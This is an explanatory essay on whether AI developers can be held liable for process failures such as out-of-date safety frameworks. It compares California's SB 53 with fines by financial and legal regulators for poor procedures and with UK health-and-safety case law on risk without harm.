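# Liability of AI developers for process failures such as stale documentation and weak oversight

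## What a process failure is, and what liability for one means

Regulators in finance, workplace safety and several other fields can penalise an organisation for bad procedure alone, such as an out-of-date manual or inattentive senior managers, without showing that anyone was harmed. In 2025 and 2026, the first statutes required developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they manage severe risks and then do what they had written. This made it a practical question whether governments can hold those developers to account in the same way.

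A process failure is a lapse in how an organisation manages risk, whether or not harm follows. For example, a company updates its model, and the new version is much better at finding security holes in software. The company's safety framework, its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, still describes the old version, with tests and safeguards chosen for a weaker system. Nobody has misused the new model or been harmed by it, but the lapse is still a process failure. What, if anything, could a regulator, a prosecutor, or a person injured by the model months later do about it?

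### Safety frameworks and model reports

A few years ago, a process failure would have carried very little liability, because no law required an AI developer to have a safety framework at all. Developers publish these frameworks under different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) defines them as corporate policies that outline a company's risk management practices and justify how those practices keep risk acceptable. According to the paper, a complete framework has a method for identifying risks, a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept, a set of mitigations, and a division of responsibility for decisions and checks.

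Much of the content takes the form of if-then commitments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: if a model proves able to meaningfully help novices make and use a biological or chemical weapon, the developer introduces stronger security, tighter controls on release and real-time monitoring.

A model report, which developers usually call a model card or system card, covers a single model. It contains the results of tests before release, basic facts about training, and known limitations. It becomes outdated when the developer changes the model after the tests, whereas a framework becomes outdated when models reach capabilities that its writers did not plan for.

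Several developers published frameworks from 2023 on, before the law required them to, and sixteen companies promised to do the same at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In 2025 the European Union published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show compliance with its AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York and Illinois now have laws of their own. The California legislature justified SB 53 in the act's opening findings by stating that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (*California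 SB 53*, 2025, reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

SB 53 also penalizes large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, so a company benefits legally from drafting its framework vaguely. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. Such commitments are hard to break, and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

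### The elements of liability

Lawyers divide liability into elements that a claimant or an authority has to prove. Duty is an obligation the law places on the defendant, and breach is conduct that falls short of it. Fault is what makes the conduct blameworthy, whether intention, knowledge, recklessness (knowingly taking a serious risk) or carelessness. Harm is loss or injury, and causation is the link between the breach and the harm. How many of these elements matter depends on what the person bringing the case wants from the court or regulator.

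| Aim of the case | Duty and breach | Fault | Causation and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory penalty (a sum payable to the state) | Yes | Depends on the rule | Not usually |
| Damages for negligence (a sum payable to a victim) | Yes | Yes, in the form of carelessness | Yes, both |
| Criminal conviction | Yes, as the offence defines the conduct | Usually intention, knowledge or recklessness | Only if the offence includes a result |
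| Court order to do or stop something | Yes, though a threatened breach may be enough | Not usually | Past harm not usually |

A regulator has the least to prove. Regulation prescribes how firms should act, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies internal governance as the main means of compliance that regulators require. A gap in governance can therefore be a breach in itself. In Britain, section 206 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to fine a firm if it considers that the firm has contravened a requirement. In March 2026 the FCA used that power to fine Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a London broker, £338,000 for weak surveillance of its clients' trading. The FCA considered the firm's negligence and the crime that its lapse might have allowed when setting the amount (*Final Notice*, 2026),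 but it could have imposed a fine under section 206 without either.

SB 53 works similarly. Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, when a large frontier developer fails to publish a compliant document or follow its own framework. (A frontier developer trains models using more than 10^26 computing operations; a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million.) The penalty clause does not mention harm, although the amount depends on the severity of the violation. So in the plain case, the Attorney General has a claim if the stale framework falls short of what the act requires, even if nobody was harmed.

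An injured person needs nearly everything in the table. According to *AI Liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2023), a victim must show a harm or loss, fault by the injurer, and a causal link between the two. In the plain case nobody has a loss, so nobody has a claim. If the model later hurt someone, that person would have to connect the injury to the company's lapse, not just to the model. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that courts can apply ordinary negligence law to AI failures, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But the taskforce also warned, the Law Gazette reported, that gaps may emerge over proving causation where autonomous systems make the decisions.

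American federal courts reject claims by unharmed plaintiffs at an even earlier stage. They will hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a "concrete" harm. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Supreme Court's position in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) is that a procedural violation without such harm is not enough.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the point to a single lapse with two groups of victims. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged thousands of consumers as possible matches for names on a government sanctions list, and they sued over its failure to use reasonable procedures. TransUnion had sent the files of 1,853 of them to third parties and kept the files of the other 6,332 in its own records, according to figures that the legal news service JD Supra takes from the oral argument. By five votes to four, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2021), the court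 let only the smaller group sue for damages, even though the bad procedure was the same for everyone. This limit applies to private plaintiffs in federal court and does not stop a state attorney general from seeking a penalty in state court.

SB 53 imposes only civil penalties, so a prosecutor would need to find a crime in other law. Manslaughter requires a death. Fraud may not require a loss, but it requires dishonesty, and forgetting to update a document is not dishonest. If an offence requires recklessness, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer could cite its adherence to industry standards as a defence. Conversely, a prosecutor might argue that a company that wrote down a danger and then ignored its own safeguards must have known of the risk. A framework that nobody remembered to revise gives that argument much less support, because it may show only that nobody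 was thinking about the new model's risks, which is careless but not reckless.

A judge can also issue a court order, or injunction, often before any damage is done. Under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, an employee who complains of retaliation can get a temporary order by showing only "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred. For the stale framework itself, the act provides only monetary remedies, but it does not limit remedies under other laws. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing under public nuisance and unfair competition law, and asked a judge to order the company to change its practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

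### Process-based and outcome-based liability

Process-based liability arises when a defendant fails to follow a required procedure, without any need to prove harm. Outcome-based liability arises only if a defined harm or result occurred. A rule is process-based if the defendant would still be liable had no harm occurred. In English criminal law, for example, dangerous driving is an offence even on an empty road, while causing death by dangerous driving requires a death.

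Legislators can turn process-based liability into outcome-based liability with a few words. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and one item on its list is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". An analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Failing to report looks like a procedural fault, but a developer owes no report under that item until somebody has been injured or killed, so liability for failing to make that report is outcome-based.

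People often confuse this distinction with the one between strict liability and negligence, which concerns fault. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* on AI liability in Europe defines strict liability as liability that does not require the defendant's fault. Strict liability can attach to a procedure or to an outcome. For example, a driver who speeds on an empty road and hits nothing still owes a fine. Her liability is process-based, and in most places it is also strict, because misreading the speedometer is no defence. A careful driver who skids on invisible ice and injures a cyclist has breached no duty, so he is not liable in negligence. But in Germany, a car's keeper is liable for injuries the car causes, regardless of fault. If the driver is also the keeper, his liability there is strict and outcome-based.

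Process-based liability can also depend on fault. Under SB 53, a developer faces no penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The act has no such exception for failing to publish a required document.

A negligence claim requires an injury, but whether the defendant was careless is a separate question that doesn't depend on the outcome. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) applies to AI developers a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is in breach if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Because P is judged before the event, a developer can be careless even when no harm follows.

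Suppose a bank has honest staff and a ten-year-old manual on money laundering, and no launderer has ever used the bank. It faces no outcome-based liability. But banks commonly have a systems-and-controls duty, which is a legal duty to have, maintain and apply adequate procedures. A bank breaches this duty if its procedures are inadequate, even if its staff are honest and no laundering has occurred. The manual's age alone does not make it inadequate. It may still be adequate if the business has hardly changed in ten years, but it probably is not if the bank has since opened an online arm that the manual does not cover.

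That uncertainty comes from another distinction, between prescriptive rules and performance standards. A prescriptive rule specifies the step a firm must take. For example, the FCA fined the broker Infinox Capital £99,200 for failing to submit 46,053 transaction reports, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA: Final Notice* (2026). A breach of that sort can be established largely by counting. A performance standard sets a quality the firm must reach and lets it choose the steps.

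Dinosaur had to keep "effective" surveillance and "adequate" risk management systems, so carrying out a procedure was not enough to comply. It had reviewed its alert settings at least once a year, but the reviews missed the faults in the system, and the FCA found it in breach. A standard like "effective" concerns the results of the surveillance system itself. This can resemble outcome-based liability, but the FCA did not have to show that any insider had made a profit.

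### Three meanings of "no proof of misuse"

Misuse here means the wrong that a procedure is meant to prevent, such as insider dealing, money laundering or harmful use of a model. When a regulator punishes bad procedure, "no proof of misuse" can mean that no misuse occurred, that nobody found any, or that nobody had to prove any.

From June to October 2024, trades that Dinosaur's clients placed through a new order system never reached the firm's automated surveillance. Alerts fell by 42% between June and September, compared with the four months before, while trades rose by 45%. In July 2025 the firm re-ran the missing trades through a new system, which generated 2,916 alerts, 2,723 of them for possible insider dealing. The firm then filed several late reports of suspicious trading. The earlier fall in alerts was therefore a result of the surveillance failure, not evidence that clients were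 behaving better. Alerts are not proof of misconduct, however, and the FCA made no finding on whether any client had dealt on inside information. It did not need to, because the breach was the lack of effective surveillance.

AI developers face the same difficulty with their tests. Bengio and colleagues caution that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The company in the plain case could truthfully report that it had found no harmful use of its new model. But if it was still running the checks it had designed for the old model, that report would be weak evidence that no harmful use had occurred.

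## Fines for poor procedures in finance and law firms where no misuse was shown

Financial regulators regularly fine firms for poor procedures even where no misuse was shown. The FCA's case against Dinosaur Merchant Bank is a useful example because the FCA published how it calculated the fine as well as its reasons.

### Dinosaur Merchant Bank

Dinosaur sold contracts for difference (CFDs), which let a client bet on the price of a share without buying it. Clients put up only part of the value of the bet, so a small price movement can bring a large profit, and the FCA considers this makes CFDs more prone to insider dealing. Until June 2024, most orders reached Dinosaur by telephone, email or Bloomberg messenger. A new order system then let clients trade directly on the markets. Before Dinosaur connected it to the surveillance software in October 2024, the software missed 2,194 trades with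 a notional value of $3.05 billion (the value of the underlying assets, not the money clients put up).

Ordinary procedures would probably have caught the fault within weeks. Dinosaur had made no person or team responsible for routing the trades to the software, and it did no risk assessment before the launch. It had no change control process, a fixed routine for checking the controls whenever the business changes. The compliance team's monthly report gave the board the number of alerts the software had produced but not the earlier months' figures, so directors could not see alerts falling while trading grew. Until December 2024, Dinosaur had no written procedure for handling alerts. It also had no written policy for reviewing the alert settings. Some types of alert had never gone off, and nobody checked whether they were switched on.

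The board did learn of a separate fault in December 2023. The software was failing to pick up items from a news feed that the insider-dealing alert needed to work. Dinosaur chased its supplier for six months before deciding to replace the system, but the new one didn't go live until April 2025, and the firm put no stopgap in place.

The FCA found that Dinosaur had breached three rules. Article 16(2) of the UK Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that arrange trades to have effective systems for detecting and reporting suspicious orders. Rule SYSC 6.1.1R in the FCA's Handbook requires adequate policies and procedures, including ones to counter the risk that criminals use the firm. Principle 3 of the Handbook requires a firm to take reasonable care to organise its affairs responsibly, "with adequate risk management systems". The missing written procedures counted against Dinosaur under both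 Handbook rules.

Suspicious-looking trades led the FCA to the case. In June 2024, a client bought CFDs in a company whose shares it had never traded through Dinosaur. Press speculation about a takeover bid appeared after the market closed that day, and the client sold the next day for a profit of £433,685. Dinosaur's staff looked at this trade but misread the date of the news and thought the client had bought afterwards. In July, the same client and another made £290,536 and £1,285,178 on a second takeover target. In early 2025, after Dinosaur had connected the two systems, a third client made £3,359,841 on CFDs that it sold shortly after an announcement about a potential sale. The software produced alerts about the size of the orders but none for insider dealing, because that alert covered only the previous seven days.

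Those profits come to about £5.4 million. The FCA expected Dinosaur to report all of these trades as suspicious, and Dinosaur filed reports on the 2024 trades after the FCA asked about them. But a report requires only reasonable suspicion, and a well-timed purchase can be luck. When it announced the fine, the FCA said only that potential abuse "could have gone undetected".

The FCA calculates fines on firms in five steps.

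| Step | What the FCA decided for Dinosaur | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove any profit from the breach | It identified none | £0 |
| 2. Seriousness | 15% of the CFD desk's revenue during the breach (£3,577,116.72) | £536,567.51 |
| 3. Aggravating and mitigating factors | Reduction of 10% | £482,911 |
| 4. Deterrence | No increase needed | £482,911 |
| 5. Settlement | Discount of 30% for settling early | £338,000 |

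(The FCA gives the figure before the discount as £482,900, and it rounded the final sum down to the nearest £100.)

Step 2 involves the most judgement. The FCA chooses one of five levels, from 0% to 20% of the relevant revenue, and it put Dinosaur at level 4. The serious weaknesses in the firm's controls and the significant risk that financial crime would go undetected counted towards a higher level. Dinosaur had been negligent rather than reckless or deliberate, and had made little or no profit from the breach, which counted towards a lower one. The FCA used the desk's revenue as an indication of "the harm or potential harm", so the fine reflects how much business went without proper surveillance, not how much damage anyone suffered.

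At step 3, the FCA counted against Dinosaur that it noticed the fault only after the regulator had asked about missing reports. The FCA gave the firm credit for cooperating, repairing its controls and deciding to close the CFD business. The case took nine months from opening to publication.

### Out-of-date documents at law firms and a Canadian bank

Dinosaur failed to monitor real trades, but other regulators have fined firms for little more than faulty paperwork. In January 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which supervises solicitors in England and Wales, reached a settlement with Penmans Law, a small firm that mostly does conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling property. Conveyancing attracts money launderers, and 2017 regulations require firms that do it to keep written policies against laundering and to review and update them regularly. According to the SRA's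 *Penmans Law Limited* (2026), the firm admitted that its policies had not fully complied with those regulations until August 2025, more than eight years after they came into force. It had also failed to maintain appropriate policies under the previous regulations, from October 2011.

The SRA checked a selection of the firm's client files and found that these and the firm's current risk assessment complied. It had no evidence of direct loss to clients or of any actual harm, but still fined the firm £12,128, plus £600 in costs.

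The SRA gives one score for the nature of the conduct and another for "harm or risk of harm", and the total decides the penalty band. A firm that has harmed nobody can therefore still get a fairly high harm score. Penmans scored three for conduct, because the breach had lasted so long and the SRA considered it reckless. It scored four for harm, entirely because its conveyancing work exposed it to money laundering, and the total of seven put it in Band C. The SRA chose the bottom of that band, which came to £14,269 based on the firm's turnover, and took off 15% for its admissions, cooperation and remedial work.

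The same SRA team, which inspects firms' controls against money laundering, has produced a steady run of these cases. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Clowes & Co settled for £12,787 (Solicitor News' *SRA fines Clowes & Co £12,787 for anti-money laundering failures*), Rowswood Legal for £8,563 (SRA's *Rowswood Legal Limited* (2026)), and Hattens Solicitors for £21,188 (Solicitor News' *Law firm hit with £21,188 fine over anti-money laundering failures* (2026)). Parnalls Solicitors paid more, £32,106, but besides problems with its documents, it had failed to follow its own procedures and do proper checks on clients (Solicitor News' *Law firm fined £32,106 after eight years of AML breaches* (2026)).

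In February 2026, FINTRAC, Canada's anti-money-laundering supervisor, imposed a penalty of C$42,075 on VersaBank of London, Ontario, partly because the bank's manual called for a required risk assessment only once every three years or sooner. The regulations require one at least every two years.

Other faults in the manual were more a matter of judgement. FINTRAC's *Administrative monetary penalty on VersaBank* (2026) criticises the bank for monitoring "elevated" and "high-risk" clients equally often, and for not properly documenting when staff should report suspected fraud. A second violation concerned the bank's practice. In at least seven instances, VersaBank had put clients in too low a risk category or had not applied the extra checks they needed. Three of those clients had already set off several of the bank's own alerts and been the subject of suspicious transaction reports. FINTRAC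 did not divide the penalty between the two violations, so it is unknown how much was for the outdated manual alone.

Two smaller cases come closer to giving such a price. FINTRAC imposed a penalty of C$24,750 on TreasureMeta, a money services business, solely for not reporting a change to its registration details (FINTRAC, 2026). VIP Realty, an Ottawa estate agency, paid C$33,000 for failing to carry out and document a review that the regulations require (FINTRAC, *Administrative monetary penalty on VIP Realty Inc*, 2026).

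FINTRAC has imposed more than 150 penalties since 2008. In 2024–25 it issued a record 23 notices of violation, totalling more than C$25 million (FINTRAC, 2026). That is a small number for a regulator that supervises banks, casinos, estate agents and several other trades. The average penalty was above C$1 million, so the penalties for stale paperwork are among the smaller ones.

### Section 204A and inside information

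American investment advisers have a similar duty concerning inside information. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires them to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies reasonably designed, given the nature of their business, to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information ("material" means that it would matter to an investor). Rule 206(4)-7 also requires written policies to prevent breaches of the act in general, and a review of those policies at least once a year.

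The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used both provisions against Marathon Asset Management in September 2024. Marathon invests in the debt of struggling companies and often joins informal committees of creditors that want to negotiate with those companies. In 2020 it joined a committee whose financial adviser had signed a confidentiality agreement and was receiving private information from the company. Marathon had not yet signed its own agreement, and it bought another €94 million of the company's bonds between September and early November, stopping on the day it signed.

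The SEC charged Marathon Asset Management with having policies that were too general, rather than with insider dealing. The policies mentioned employees who sit on creditors' committees but gave staff no procedure for finding out how a committee's adviser handled confidential information. Bloomberg's *Marathon Asset to Pay $1.5 Million Over Internal Policy Lapse* (2024) reported that the regulator did not accuse the firm of using any information improperly. A footnote in the SEC's *In the Matter of Marathon Asset Management, L.P.* (2024) states that neither of the sections Marathon was charged under requires the agency to find an underlying violation. The SEC called the breach wilful, which in this context means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

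The SEC's case against Sound Point Capital Management, a month earlier, came much closer to proven misuse. Sound Point managed collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), securities backed by a pool of company loans and sold in slices, with the riskiest slice taking the first losses. By late June 2019, some of its staff had learned in confidence that a media company needed rescue financing. On 30 July, Sound Point sold parts of the riskiest slices of two CLOs that contained loans to that company. Its compliance department approved the sales because the insider trading policy covered a company's own securities and did not mention CLOs that held loans to it. The news came out the next day, and the slices lost about $685,000. One buyer threatened to sue, and Sound Point paid it the roughly $350,000 it demanded.

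The SEC charged Sound Point only with a policy failure, and the firm agreed to pay $1.8 million. In a statement included in Bloomberg's *Sound Point to Pay $1.8 Million Penalty Over SEC Allegations* (2024), the firm pointed out that the matter included no finding of insider trading or misuse.

Sound Point's conduct after the 2019 sale is more relevant to stale documentation. The firm started checking trades in its own CLOs for this problem almost at once, but did not write the procedure down until July 2022. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Sound Point Capital Management, LP* (2024), the three-year delay was part of the breach. This is the reverse of paper compliance, in which a firm keeps documents that satisfy a rule while its practice stays unsafe. For CLOs that other firms managed, Sound Point had neither the checks nor a written procedure until 2024.

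Advisers had some reason to complain about the standard. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *SEC Enforcement Actions Reflect Expanding Focus on Advisers' Policies and Procedures* (2024) that policies drafted like Sound Point's had previously been enough to avoid regulatory action. Marathon and Sound Point both settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court examined whether their policies were inadequate.

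One firm, Silver Point Capital, refused to settle. Its consultant had received confidential information about Puerto Rico's debt while the firm was buying Puerto Rico's bonds. The SEC sued in December 2024, alleging that the firm's weak enforcement of its policies had created a "substantial risk" of misuse (SEC, 2024). Silver Point replied that the claims had "absolutely no basis", and the SEC dropped the case in April 2025. The agency gave no explanation when it first moved to dismiss, and the court had not considered the merits. Dean and Burton, in *Why a Rare SEC Dismissal May Not Reflect a New Approach*, advised firms not to draw broad conclusions from the dismissal.

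Later SEC statements suggest that the agency is less willing to bring such cases. In her first public remarks as enforcement director, Judge Ryan said she was confident that many compliance violations "should not – and do not – result in enforcement cases" (Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Enforcement Director's First Public Remarks Signal Greater Emphasis on Due Process*). SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers in 2026 that the enforcement division was pursuing those who cause harm or are very likely to (Nicodemus, 2026). A then acting director said that firms that make honest mistakes and fix them are not targets either (Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Section 204A has not changed, so an adviser with poor policies is as liable as it was in 2024, but the SEC is less likely to act unless someone has been harmed or soon might be.

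### When fraud gets through or reports go unfiled

The largest penalties are for lapses that had consequences. In March 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) fined the broker-dealer Canaccord Genuity $80 million. Canaccord was one of the busiest traders of very cheap, thinly traded shares, which attract fraudsters because a little promotion can move the price a lot. It relied on automated reports to spot manipulation, but staff left many unread for months or years. When FINRA, the industry's own regulator, asked for evidence of the reviews, two compliance employees falsified it.

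Investors lost money. In one scheme, a Canaccord customer bought 98% of a small company's tradable shares for $100,000, hired telemarketers to promote them, and sold them for illicit proceeds of more than $2.5 million before the price collapsed. Canaccord traded the stock throughout and reported nothing about it to FinCEN. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), Canaccord failed to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports. Canaccord admitted the facts and the violations. It will pay the Treasury $35 million, because FinCEN credited $40 million that the firm is paying to FINRA and the SEC and suspended another $5 million.

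On 13 October 2026, FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, including $750 million payable to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC found that the bank had failed to report between 18% and 44% of potentially suspicious activity, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). The bank had too few investigators, and its monitoring software often failed to open a case. FinCEN found that the bank had reported more than $5 billion of suspicious activity late or not at all. The bank admitted wilful violations (IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*).

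The authorities showed that Bank of America had failed to pass on warnings, some about possible drug money and Chinese laundering networks, but they did not have to show what each payment was for. The $5 billion is not a measure of laundered money, because suspicious activity does not by itself establish that a customer committed a crime (IBTimes UK, *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties*, 2026).

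In December 2024, the OCC had ordered the bank to correct its controls and hire an independent consultant, but had not fined it (Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024)). The record fine came almost two years later, when the OCC judged the bank's progress inadequate. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026), UBS Financial Services was also penalized largely for failing to make changes after a 2018 order. Its $125 million penalty in August 2026 was the largest on any broker-dealer under the US law against money laundering.

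### What harm adds

These cases suggest that harm can increase a fine but is not required for liability. Canaccord's is the clearest example because FinCEN treats the two separately. The firm broke the law by failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, for which FinCEN can charge up to $71,545 a day. Over the more than six years the order covers, the maximum for this failure would have been about $165 million, roughly double the actual penalty, without counting any fraud or unfiled reports. Investors' losses appear only later in the order, among the ten factors FinCEN weighs when deciding whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be.

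Failing to file a suspicious trading report is a separate violation with its own maximum penalty, so a lapse that lets suspicious trades through can lead to further breaches as well as make the first one more serious. But the duty to report depends on suspicion, so a firm can break it even if the customer turns out to be innocent.

FINTRAC's penalties give a rough idea of how fines differ by type of breach. VIP Realty paid C$33,000 for one violation, the missing review. The New Brunswick Lotteries and Gaming Corporation paid C$399,712.50, about twelve times as much, also for one violation, failing to report suspicious transactions (FINTRAC's *Administrative monetary penalty on the New Brunswick Lotteries and Gaming Corporation* (2026)). First Nations Bank of Canada paid just over C$600,000 for five violations. Langton (2025), in *FINTRAC imposes $600K penalty on First Nations Bank of Canada*,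 described the most serious as missing reports in 31% of the files that FINTRAC reviewed. An estate agency and a provincial lottery differ in many other ways, so the type of breach does not explain the whole gap between their fines.

Harm sometimes seems to add very little to the fine. Sound Point's buyers lost hundreds of thousands of dollars overnight and Marathon's case involved no identified loss, yet the two penalties were only $300,000 apart. The SEC did not explain either figure. The fines range from £8,563 to $1.2 billion, and the size of the firm, the length of the breach and whether the firm had ignored earlier warnings probably explain more of that range than harm does.

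Harm, or the suspicion of it, strongly affects which cases regulators open. The FCA looked into Dinosaur because some clients had made profits that were hard to explain, but ordinary inspections uncovered the failures at Penmans and VersaBank. A regulator without an inspection programme would mostly learn of poor procedures after something had gone wrong, so its fines would seem to depend on harm even if the law did not require it.

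### Four conditions for a procedural fine

Each of these fines depended on a written duty that existed before the lapse. Regulations required Penmans to review and update its policies, and section 204A required Marathon to have a policy on inside information. Without such a rule, a regulator has no breach to punish, though keeping an old manual may be unwise and the manual may be useful evidence in a later lawsuit.

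The duty also needs a standard of adequacy, or a firm could satisfy it with any document. A prescriptive rule, such as the two-year interval in VersaBank's case, is easy to apply. Performance standards such as "effective" and "reasonably designed" are harder to apply, but they cover problems that their drafters did not foresee, such as a creditors' committee whose adviser has inside information. However, a firm may not learn what these standards require until its regulator objects, as WilmerHale argued about Sound Point.

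Enforcing rules on procedures also requires someone who can inspect the firm's records. The FCA could spot trades that Dinosaur had missed, and it later visited the firm. The SRA read Penmans' policies and client files. Access is not always enough. FINRA criticised Canaccord's surveillance as early as 2013, and the firm promised improvements that it did not complete. But without access, an authority has only the firm's word that its procedures work. California's SB 53 sets a written duty and a maximum penalty, but neither would be much use against an AI developer whose internal records nobody could inspect.

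Finally, a regulator needs a way to set penalties when there is no loss to measure. The FCA starts from the revenue of the business concerned, the SRA from the firm's turnover and a risk score, and FinCEN from a maximum penalty per day. Regulators can also penalise individual managers, under separate rules. Penalties linked to revenue or time grow with the size of the firm or the length of the delay, whereas a fixed sum per violation may cost a very large company less than keeping its documents up to date.

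## Liability for risk without harm: workplaces, medicines and data security

Financial regulators mostly punish lapses that could allow a crime. Other laws deal with lapses that could injure people or expose their data, harms closer to those governments fear from AI models. These laws do not always require harm either, but they define the violation differently. A British employer commits an offence by exposing people to a risk. An American drug maker breaks the law by departing from good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with its drugs. Companies that hold personal data have to keep it reasonably secure, and American courts have had to decide how vague such a duty can be.

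### Workplaces

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 states its main duties broadly. Under section 2, an employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 covers everyone else the business may affect. The employer must, again so far as is reasonably practicable, run the business so that it does not expose them to health or safety risks. Breach of either section is a crime, and an individual can go to prison for up to two years.

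In the leading case on the meaning of "risk", inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers at one of the Science Museum's buildings. The museum faced a charge under the 1974 act although nobody had caught the disease, according to Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that "risk" means a possibility of danger, so prosecutors did not have to show that the bacteria had reached anyone. The court thought that the narrower meaning the museum had argued for would make section 3 much harder to enforce. It thought this meaning would also weaken inspectors' powers to enter premises, demand improvements and stop dangerous work, powers that are most useful before anybody is hurt.

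In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the defendants' argument that prosecutors had to identify and prove each thing the employer had done wrong. A worker had died while driving a dumper truck on a building site. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, he had no seat belt on, and the investigation found that nobody had provided training or helmets or carried out a risk assessment. Lord Hope said, in a passage quoted in the Court of Appeal's *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), that sections 2 and 3 "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent". Prosecutors have to prove only that the employer failed to do so. The employer then has a defence under section 40 if it can prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

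Harm still matters as evidence. If a worker is hurt, the accident usually shows that there was a risk. If nobody is hurt, Lord Hope said, prosecutors have to identify the risk and prove how the employer breached its duty, which is likely to take more evidence. A case like the Science Museum's is therefore harder to prove than one that follows a death, although the offence is the same. But an accident does not always prove the offence. Lord Hope gave the example of a headmaster who was convicted after a pupil lost his footing on a playground step, with tragic consequences. He won his appeal because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk, and the act does not cover trivial or fanciful ones.

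*EGS* concerned an electric gate at a block of flats. A nine-year-old boy leaned through a 160 mm gap beside the gate and pressed the exit button on the back of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. The trial judge dismissed the charge against the company that had installed the electrical parts, partly because he thought it could not have foreseen the risk. Installers commonly put the button there, and no standard forbade it. The Court of Appeal revived the case. It held that prosecutors had to prove only that the company had exposed people to a more than trivial risk, not that the risk was foreseeable or that the company had caused the accident. Under a duty like this, an AI developer could not defeat the charge just by showing that it had followed usual industry practice, though this might help it to argue that it could not reasonably have done more.

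Section 40 is unusual because it puts a burden of proof on the defendant in a criminal trial. A nursing home company challenged this after a resident died from scalding bathwater, arguing that it should only have to raise some evidence on the point, which prosecutors would then have to disprove. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) because the House of Lords had already approved *R v Davies*, an earlier decision that gave several reasons for putting the burden on the employer. Those reasons included that a business entering a regulated field accepts its controls, and that prosecutors still have to prove the duty and the exposure to risk. The employer also knows what it did and why, and in complicated cases it may have the only relevant expertise. A minister gave a similar reason in Hansard (1975), saying that an employer complying with the act must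 already have considered which precautions were practicable.

The *Davies* court admitted that the rule has a serious drawback, because it lets a jury convict an employer despite a reasonable doubt about whether the employer could have done more. One of the court's reasons for accepting the rule was that the offence did not carry a prison sentence. That reason is weaker now that the offence can carry one.

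The argument about expertise applies strongly to AI developers, whose staff know much more about an unreleased model than any regulator. But SB 53 has no equivalent of section 40, so California's Attorney General would have to prove that a developer's procedures fell short.

Britain also has safety rules that require a particular procedure. In 2013 John Flowers, a linesman, was clearing ivy from an electricity pole with a handsaw when he cut through the belt holding him and fell to his death. The jury acquitted his employer, Electricity North West, of failing to assess the risks properly and of breaching section 2. It convicted the company only of breaching a requirement in 2005 regulations to plan work at height properly. The job needed a mobile platform, and nobody had arranged for one to be available throughout. Because there were platforms at a nearby yard and another team had one on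 site, the trial judge concluded that the poor planning had not created a foreseeable risk.

In *Electricity North West Ltd, R v* (2018), the company argued that planning makes sense only in relation to a foreseeable risk. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that work at height is inherently dangerous, so the duty to plan it is strict, and the lack of a foreseeable risk affected only the sentence. This comes close to punishing poor planning for its own sake. Liability did not depend on paperwork, however. The trial judge accepted that the company's general written assessment, together with whatever the linesmen decided on the day, was enough to assess the risks, even though the linesmen did not necessarily write their decisions down. The company had failed to arrange for the right equipment.

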